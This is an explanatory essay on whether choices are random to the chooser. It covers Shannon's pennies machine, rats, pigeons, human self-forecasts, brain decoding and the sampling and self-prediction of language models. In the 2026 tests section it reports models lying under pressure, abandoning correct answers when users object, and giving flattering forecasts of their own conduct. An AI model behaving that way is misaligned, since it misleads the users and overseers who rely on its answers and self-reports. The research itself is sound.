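Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes Shannon's memo on how the machine worked. It sorted the state of play into eight situations using three facts: whether the player had won or lost the round before last, whether they had then repeated or changed their choice, and whether they had won or lost the last round. For each situation, the machine stored what the player had done next the last two times it occurred. If the player had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted they would do it again.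 Otherwise it guessed at random.

For example, suppose a player wins with heads, stays with heads and loses. If the player switched the last two times this happened, the machine predicts tails.

Hagelbarger's machine used the same eight situations, defined from the machine's side of the game. For each one, it kept a running score between −3 and +3 of whether repeating or changing would have won. Because the range was narrow, recent plays could quickly outweigh old habits. If the machine had won on both of its last two visits to a situation, it followed the score. If it had won on only one, it followed the score with odds of three to one, and if it had lost on both, it played at random.

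*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) reports that both machines usually beat people. The engineers connected the two machines and let them play several thousand games, which Shannon's won by a ratio of about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues programmed both and ran ten rematches. Shannon's machine won all ten after 200 rounds, by an average of 113 to 87, though Hagelbarger's led in three after 50 rounds.

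A few relays were therefore enough to detect habits that players wanted to hide. But a player who knew the rules and kept track of the eight memories could work out the machine's next prediction whenever it wasn't choosing at random, and then play the opposite.

### Rats against three computers

Rats can do something similar. In *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014) had rats choose between a left and a right port while a computer predicted each choice from the earlier ones. A rat could get a reward only by choosing the port the computer had not predicted. A rat choosing perfectly at random would earn a reward on 50% of trials, because the computer could do no better than chance.

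The weakest computer checked whether the rat preferred one port after each recent pattern of choices and rewards, but acted on a preference only if it was strong enough. Rats earned rewards on 41.6% of trials in their first session against it. Some later reached 60%, more than random choice can earn. These rats must have learned something about how the computer made its predictions.

An intermediate computer also acted on the rats' weaker preferences, and the strongest used a machine-learning method called boosting, which combines many weak trends into one prediction. If the rats had made the same choices against the strongest computer as against the weakest, their reward would have fallen to 30.6%. When they actually faced it, they earned about as much as before because their choices contained fewer patterns.

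The rats might have been using a more complicated strategy that the computer couldn't detect. To check, Tervo and colleagues changed the task so that the sequence left-left-right always earned a reward. A rat that repeated it perfectly would earn a reward on 33% of trials, compared with about 16% for random choices. Rats that had played against the intermediate computer discovered the sequence within three sessions. Rats that had played against the strongest computer didn't, even though they had produced the sequence by chance about as often in the first session.

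The researchers also simulated learners that chose whichever port had given the most reward after each recent pattern. None of them did both as well as the rats against the strongest computer and as badly as the rats on the hidden sequence. The rats had therefore probably stopped using the results of their earlier choices.

The anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region, was important for this change. When the researchers silenced this region with a drug, rats that had learned the hidden sequence lost it. Against the intermediate computer, silencing it raised the rats' rewards from 44.5% to 47.6% because their choices became less predictable. Against the strongest computer, silencing it made no detectable difference, as expected if the rats were no longer relying on it.

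Another region, the locus coeruleus, supplies the cingulate cortex with noradrenaline, a chemical that affects how nerve cells respond. Tervo and colleagues altered this supply in genetically modified rats, then tested them on the hidden sequence.

| Previous opponent | Noradrenaline supply | Trials rewarded in the third session |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate computer | Normal | 23.8% |
| Intermediate computer | Increased | 12.7% |
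| Strongest computer | Normal | 14.5% |
| Strongest computer | Reduced | 22.2% |

Raising noradrenaline prevented rats from learning the sequence, and lowering it restored the ability in rats that had lost it. This is stronger evidence than records of the rats' choices alone, because the researchers could turn the apparently random behavior on and off.

According to HHMI, the institute where the researchers worked, the rats sometimes kept choosing randomly when it no longer helped them. People may do this too. *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* found that players of a competitive game tended to choose more randomly after a loss, and that those who did so more were less successful. Choosing randomly may still be a safe default against an opponent who is good at prediction.

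Pigeons randomize when a pattern is too hard to remember. Icard describes a 1993 experiment in which Armando Machado rewarded pigeons for producing all sequences of a given length equally often. For single pecks, alternating between left and right is enough, and the pigeons learned to do it. For pairs, the best pattern is to repeat LLRR (left, left, right, right), which they learned with slightly more difficulty. For sequences of three, the best pattern is to repeat LLLRLRRR. No pigeon found it, but nearly all eventually pecked in a way that statistical tests couldn't distinguish from coin tosses.

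### Forecasts by oneself and by others

Psychologists have often asked people to predict their own behavior. In 2000, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning reported that 83% of a group of students expected to buy at least one daffodil in a coming charity sale, while the students expected only 56% of their peers to buy one. 43% of the students bought one, so they predicted other people's behavior better than their own.

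But a group can be far too optimistic and still contain people who know something about their own behavior. Suppose all the buyers were among the 83% who had expected to buy. Then about 52% of those who said yes bought a daffodil, and none of those who said no did, so knowing a student's answer would improve on a prediction based only on the overall rate of 43%. In 2006 Epley and Dunning found that self-knowledge tends to make forecasts more biased overall, but also better at distinguishing the people who will do something from those who won't.

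Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross found something similar in 1999 when they asked students how long their romantic relationships would last. The students' roommates and parents tended to give more accurate forecasts than the students. Yet the students' ratings of relationship quality were a better predictor of whether the relationship would survive than anyone's forecast. Like Lloyd, who failed to forecast his usual lunch, the students had useful evidence about their future and didn't make full use of it.

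These people sometimes predicted their own behavior poorly, but it wasn't random to them, because they could have used what they already knew to predict it more accurately than the base rate did.

### Decoding a choice before the person reports it

A brain scanner might reveal information that the person can't use. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues asked people in a scanner to press a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. The letter on a screen changed every half second, and after each press the participants reported which letter they had seen when they decided. They usually reported deciding within the second before the press.

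A program learned to recognize patterns of brain activity that preceded left and right presses. Patterns in the frontopolar cortex, behind the forehead, helped predict the choice 7 seconds before the reported decision. Because the scanner measures changes in the blood, which lag behind nerve cell activity, Soon and colleagues estimated that the information was present up to 10 seconds before the decision. The predictions were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the scan supplied only about 0.03 bits of information about each choice.

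Critics suspect that some of this comes from the previous choice. If people tend to switch, a trace left in the brain by the last press will help to predict the next one. Lages and colleagues illustrate this with ten choices between subtracting and adding: S, A, A, A, S, A, S, A, S, S. Each option appears five times, but A is followed by S in three cases out of five, and S is followed by A in three out of four. Someone who guessed the first choice at random and then always predicted a switch would be right 65% of the time on average.

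The example unfairly favors the critics because it finds the tendencies and tests them on the same ten choices. Even a few real coin tosses will usually show some such pattern. In *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks*, Allefeld, Soon and colleagues (2013) ran a fair test on data from the original experiment, learning each person's tendencies from some runs and using them to predict the choices in another. Predictions from the previous choice alone were 64% accurate on average. Overall, the 12 people switched 65% of the time.

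This doesn't prove that the scanner was detecting the previous choice. Soon and colleagues checked for information carried over between trials and reported none, and the presses were about 20 seconds apart. Allefeld and colleagues add that the two accuracies aren't directly comparable, because the program used brain activity combined over whole runs instead of single choices. Lages and colleagues recommend testing the scans separately after each kind of previous choice, which would show whether the scans improve on predictions made from the previous choice alone.

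Either way, the result gives little evidence that the scans provided information the participants could not have had. They could have remembered their last press and, with a record of their own habits, predicted the next one about as well as the program did.

### Noise that builds up to a movement

A slow change in the brain's electrical activity, called the readiness potential, comes before voluntary movements. In the 1980s the physiologist Benjamin Libet showed that it begins before people say they have decided to move. Many took this to mean that the brain had already made the decision. In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that the readiness potential mostly reflects random fluctuations. In their model, a quantity x changes in each short time step Δt by

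(I − kx)Δt + noise

Here I is a weak, steady push toward moving, and k is the rate at which the accumulated activity leaks away. The movement begins when x reaches a threshold. Without noise, x would settle at I/k, which is below the threshold, so it needs a fluctuation to reach it. If researchers align many recordings at the moment of movement and average them, they see a gradual rise, because they have selected the moments when fluctuations happened to push x upward. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that the brain had already decided to move when the rise began.

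To test this, the researchers sometimes interrupted people who were waiting to move and asked them to press a button at once. The fastest presses tended to follow a slow change in electrical activity like the readiness potential, as if the person had already happened to be near the threshold when interrupted.

Random fluctuations may not fully explain self-initiated actions. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) had people choose when to skip a long wait in some trials and skip on instruction in others. The variability of the brain's electrical activity fell more before self-chosen skips than before instructed ones, which suggests some consistent preparation.

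The noise may also be partly predictable. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, notes that fluctuations in the brain are correlated over time, unlike a series of coin tosses. An observer who saw high activity could therefore expect it to stay high for a while.

Calling something "noise" in such a model doesn't show that it is due to chance. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes argue in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (2023) that the evidence for random fluctuations is still indirect, and that a model with deterministic accumulation can explain the data in a similar way. Researchers who simulate the noise on a computer normally use a pseudorandom generator, so a fixed rule produces the fluctuations even in the supposedly random model.

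Icard notes that the exact timing of a single nerve cell's signals often looks random but seems to depend in a regular way on the voltage across the cell's membrane. If so, any chance involved must arise earlier, perhaps at the level of molecules.

Tervo and colleagues say that no experiment could prove their rats' choices came from a truly random process. A Bell experiment on photons can at least rule out large classes of hidden causes by comparing results from two distant stations. A record of one rat's choices allows no such comparison, and a good enough pseudorandom generator in the rat's brain could have produced the same record.

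## A language model choosing its next word

A language model is easier to examine than a rat's brain because engineers can record every number it calculates. It also works out how likely each option is in one step and picks an option in another, while a brain may mix the two.

### From scores to a word

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model's vocabulary typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain the steps in *The Token Not Taken*. A neural network takes in all the text so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. A separate piece of software, the sampler, picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

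Suppose someone asks a model to name a drink, and only "tea" and "coffee" score high enough to matter. If tea scores 1.847 and coffee scores 1, then

P(tea) = e^(1.847/T) / (e^(1.847/T) + e^(1/T))

The temperature, T, is a setting outside the network. At a temperature of 1, the odds are 7 to 3 in favor of tea. Changing the temperature raises these odds to the power 1/T, so a temperature of 0.5 squares them, giving 49 to 9.

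| Temperature | Tea | Coffee | Uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.02% | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 15.5% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 60.4% | 39.6% | 0.97 |

At a temperature of 1, the sampler picks a token by drawing a number between 0 and 1 from a pseudorandom generator. It picks "tea" if the number is below 0.7 and "coffee" otherwise.

A single pick can have large effects because it becomes part of the text that the network reads next. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer service program that receives the same complaint in two runs. It looks up the order in one run and passes the complaint to a human in the other, because the sampler picked a different token.

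### Who could predict the pick

A user who asks for a drink in many separate conversations will get tea about 70% of the time. The last ten answers won't help the user predict the next one, so the pick is random for the user by Eagle's definition.

The randomness is only apparent, because an engineer who knows the generator's seed can calculate the next number. If it is 0.83, the engineer knows the answer will be coffee. Hydari and Iqbal provide a script that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small language model, and gives both the same prompt and seed. On an ordinary processor with matching software, the two copies should sample the same 40 tokens.

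The network's position is closer to the user's. It calculates the 70% without access to the generator's number, and it receives the pick only as part of its next input. Earlier picks give some information about the generator's state, since each shows which side of 0.7 a number fell on. Transformers can learn to predict weak generators from this kind of information, but only after special training, which developers do not normally give a language model.

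This doesn't make a model's text random to it in general. After "Once upon a", the network gives "time" a probability close to 1, far above the word's frequency in English. The pick is random to the network only in the sense that, once it has fully used the text so far, no other information available to it improves the forecast.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. This requires no random number, so the same question should always get the same answer, but in practice the answer sometimes changes.

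*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the changes to arithmetic rather than to a random draw. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, it gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

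According to *LLM-42* (2026), the order changes because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and it divides up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. A request may share a batch with three others at one moment and with thirty at the next, and the change in batch size slightly alters the scores. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

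The engineer with the seed has the same problem at higher temperatures, because rounding also shifts the probabilities, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out. If the probability of tea moves from 0.70000 to 0.70001, the engineer's forecast will fail only when the generator's number falls between the two, about once in 100,000 picks. To rule out these failures, the engineer would have to know how the server will do the arithmetic.

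The 2025 preprint *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, by Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues, argues that a run may be impossible to repeat because rounding and the variable timing of many processors create tiny differences that the network amplifies chaotically. The preprint calls such computation "mortal", and suggests that its unpredictability could be a basis for genuinely new behavior and might help explain why language models are so capable.

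This evidence shows that some runs are hard to repeat, not that they are undetermined. If an answer changes because other people sent more requests, the complete state of the server could still have determined it. Hydari and Iqbal cite work at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, showing that individual calculations can be deterministic once the batch size is fixed. Physical chance may affect the timing of processors, but the preprint offers no evidence that it does.

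Karelin and colleagues also propose a test. If removing the randomness doesn't affect what a system does, the randomness had no constructive role. They acknowledge that deterministic methods exist and are usually slower. But they don't show that a model loses any ability or originality when it runs deterministically, so they haven't shown that randomness has a constructive role in language models.

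### Where the mind ends

Whether a language model is random to itself depends on which parts count as "itself". If only the network counts, nothing is picked at random. The network outputs a list of probabilities, and the same text and arithmetic always produce the same list, though the network may not be able to predict it before finishing the calculation.

If we count the sampler as part of the system, the system's output is a word. The network has no access to the generator's state, so the system's best forecast of its own answer is still 70% tea, and the choice is random to the system itself. The choice need not be chancy, because the system's complete state includes the generator's and therefore determines the word. The same is true of the rock-paper-scissors player with a hidden rule in his brain. If an engineer replaced the generator with a device that measures photons, and if quantum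 events happen by chance, the choice would be chancy, but neither the user nor the network could detect the difference.

If the system includes tools for running other programs, the model might be able to predict the pick by finding the random number generator's seed and calculating the coming numbers. It would have to count the tokens it writes while working out the forecast, because each one uses up another number. The forecast would also become part of the model's input and might change the probabilities, which is a common problem when a predictor is part of the system it predicts.

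Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Once the reasoning contains "I'll say coffee", the probability of coffee in the answer may be close to 1. A random pick may have led to that sentence, but the final answer is no longer random to the model.

Nothing in the software makes any one of these boundaries the right one. For a comparison with people, the boundary that includes both the network and the sampler seems better, because a person ordering a drink names one drink rather than listing probabilities for several.

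### What "stochastic" means in "stochastic parrot"

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the phrase, quotes their definition of a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. They wrote that the system uses probabilistic information about how these forms combine, but not their meaning.

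The probabilities in the definition describe which words go together in the training text, although "haphazardly" may suggest the sampler's random pick. Setting the temperature to zero would remove that random pick, but it wouldn't address the criticism that the model produces text without regard to meaning.

The essay separates seven claims made with the phrase. One is that a model only records how often tokens follow one another. According to the essay, this has been refuted, because networks form internal representations that also work for text unlike their training data. A table of past sequences could also cover very few of the possible ones. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens. Other claims concern reasoning, goals and accountability, and using a pseudorandom generator to pick the next token doesn't settle any of them.

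### Training models to predict themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could learn to predict their own answers. They might ask a model for the second letter of the answer it would give if asked to continue a list of animals. The model had to reply at once, without first writing out that answer.

Before any special training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common reply. The researchers then trained them on 30,000 examples of their own behavior, and GPT-4o's accuracy on kinds of tasks not included in the training rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

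GPT-4o might have learned what it needed from the examples alone. To check, the researchers also trained other models to predict the same behavior.

| Model being predicted | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o was generally the more capable model, yet it predicted Llama less accurately than Llama predicted itself. Extra examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy leveled off at 35.2%.

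These forecasts concerned answers at temperature zero. The researchers also asked whether models knew their own probabilities at a temperature of 1. In their example, a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, so the second letter is "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. A model with perfect self-knowledge would forecast those probabilities. In one such test, training on its own behavior reduced Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. A model trained on another's behavior still had an error of 21.3 points.

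A model that knew the 70/30 split exactly would still have 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the next letter. It could not reduce this uncertainty by studying its own network more closely, because the missing information is in the generator.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may simulate themselves, working out an answer internally and then finding its second letter. This would explain why they failed with longer answers. For example, when they forecast the name of the main character in a story they would write, they did no better than always guessing the most common name. The advantage also disappeared when Llama forecast whether it would change its answer under pressure. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and a GPT-4o trained on Llama's behavior was right 76.5% of the time.

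### Self-knowledge or knowledge of similar models?

A model might predict itself well only because it is good at predicting similar models, and no other model is as similar to it as it is to itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) describes a test designed to distinguish this explanation from introspection.

The researchers tested 21 open models without extra training. For pairs of sentences that differed in grammar, they measured the probability each model gave to each sentence, and separately asked the model which sentence was better. They then compared each model's stated preferences with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. Some models differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

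A model's stated preferences generally matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. But once the researchers controlled for similarity, the preferences didn't match the model's own probabilities any better than other models' probabilities. A second experiment, on predicting words, gave the same result. These results show that if a model predicts itself better than one rather different model can, that is only weak evidence that it has special access to itself. They don't refute the earlier experiment, in which the models had been trained to predict themselves.

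*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models predict themselves better than they predict other models because they can use their own learned concepts, but that this doesn't show that they inspect their own processing. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, also note that the trained models could be simulating themselves without representing their own internal states. The distinction between simulation and introspection matters little for the question of randomness, since a simulation can forecast well whether or not it counts as introspection.

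Singh and colleagues also reexamined experiments in which models had learned to predict labels based on their own internal activity. Simple programs given only the input did at least as well, so the models may not have used any information about their internal activity.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) had four models write a factual, ordinary or crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then say whether their sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did. We would expect this if temperature is set outside the network and the network can infer it only from the text.

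### The 2026 tests

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested behavior that matters more than the second letter of a word. They compared 12 models, counting versions with and without written reasoning separately, on nine sets of tests of behavior such as bias, lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. Each model forecast how often it would behave in a certain way in different situations. A correlation of 1 would mean that its forecasts rose and fell exactly in line with its behavior, and 0 that they were no guide.

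| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| Its own forecast, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its own forecast, after seeing its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Its own forecast, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its forecast for "capable AI agents in general", from the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, from the same questions | 0.35 |
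| The average behavior of other models | 0.53 |

Newer and larger models were better at forecasting how AI systems behave, but not at identifying what was distinctive about themselves. Models also gave more flattering forecasts about themselves than about AI agents in general. One version of Llama predicted that it would never give up a correct answer under pressure in any school subject.

Training a model on its own record helped only narrowly. It also changed the behavior the model was meant to predict, so the model's predictions partly described how it had behaved before training.

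These models predicted their own behavior poorly, but it was not random to them by Eagle's standard, which is based on the best available forecast. A model could predict itself fairly well by using the records of other models, much as the students in the daffodil experiment could have learned from what they expected of their peers.

Some evidence suggests that models do have special access to themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compares a model's explanation of its answer with explanations by models from other families that gave the same answer. In every family, the model's own explanation was a better guide to its behavior. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence for special access mixed.

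### Asking a model to toss a coin

Having a sampler doesn't ensure that a model can toss a coin fairly, because the sampler uses the probabilities that the network gives it. If the network gives heads a probability of 99.99%, the sampler will almost always produce heads, however good its random numbers are.

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, asked models to output 1 with a stated probability and 0 otherwise. They made 100 separate requests for each whole-number percentage from 0 to 100. When the prompt stated only the probability of a 1, Llama's share of 1s missed the target by 25 points on average. When the prompt stated both probabilities, the best wording halved the error. Yet the same model was good at recognizing when a record of 100 results did not match a stated probability.

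The researchers reduced the error by supplying a random proposal and asking the model only whether to accept it. If a fair coin proposes tea or coffee and the goal is tea 70% of the time, the model should accept every proposal of tea and three in seven of coffee, and ask for a new proposal after each rejection. Averaged over several wordings, Llama's error fell from about 20 points to 6, though much of the randomness now came from outside the model.

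Newer models also did badly. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 probability distributions. When asked for 1,000 numbers one at a time, 10 of the 11 models failed the statistical test for every distribution. When asked for all 1,000 in one reply, the typical model passed one of the 15 tests and the best passed six. In a single reply, a model can see its earlier numbers and correct an imbalance, as people do when they invent coin tosses.

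Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found an extreme case with GPT-4o. They asked it 200 times to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and it chose A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. It answered heads in 85% of coin flips, and when asked for a random number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of replies. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 about half the time.

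A higher temperature would not have solved the problem. For some requests, the leading token's score was 14 points above the next. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of nearly 17 by the temperature formula, but the highest available setting was 2.

The description of 70% and 30% matched the request but not GPT-4o's own behavior, which was to choose A every time. With an accurate description of itself, GPT-4o could have predicted its choice perfectly, so the choice was not random to it, even though it had a working sampler.

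The training that turns a model into a helpful assistant seems to make this worse. Jang and colleagues found that the choices of one model, OLMo-2, moved further from the requested distributions with each stage of that training. More training on ordinary text and code did not have this effect on another model.

Further training can also reverse the problem. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues trained 12 models to draw numbers from stated distributions. On kinds of distribution the models had not practiced, the error typically fell to between a quarter and a half of its earlier size, though some models became worse at arithmetic. Such training makes a model's choices harder for the model itself to predict. If GPT-4o learned to choose A exactly 70% of the time, its uncertainty about its next choice would rise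 from almost nothing to 0.88 bits.
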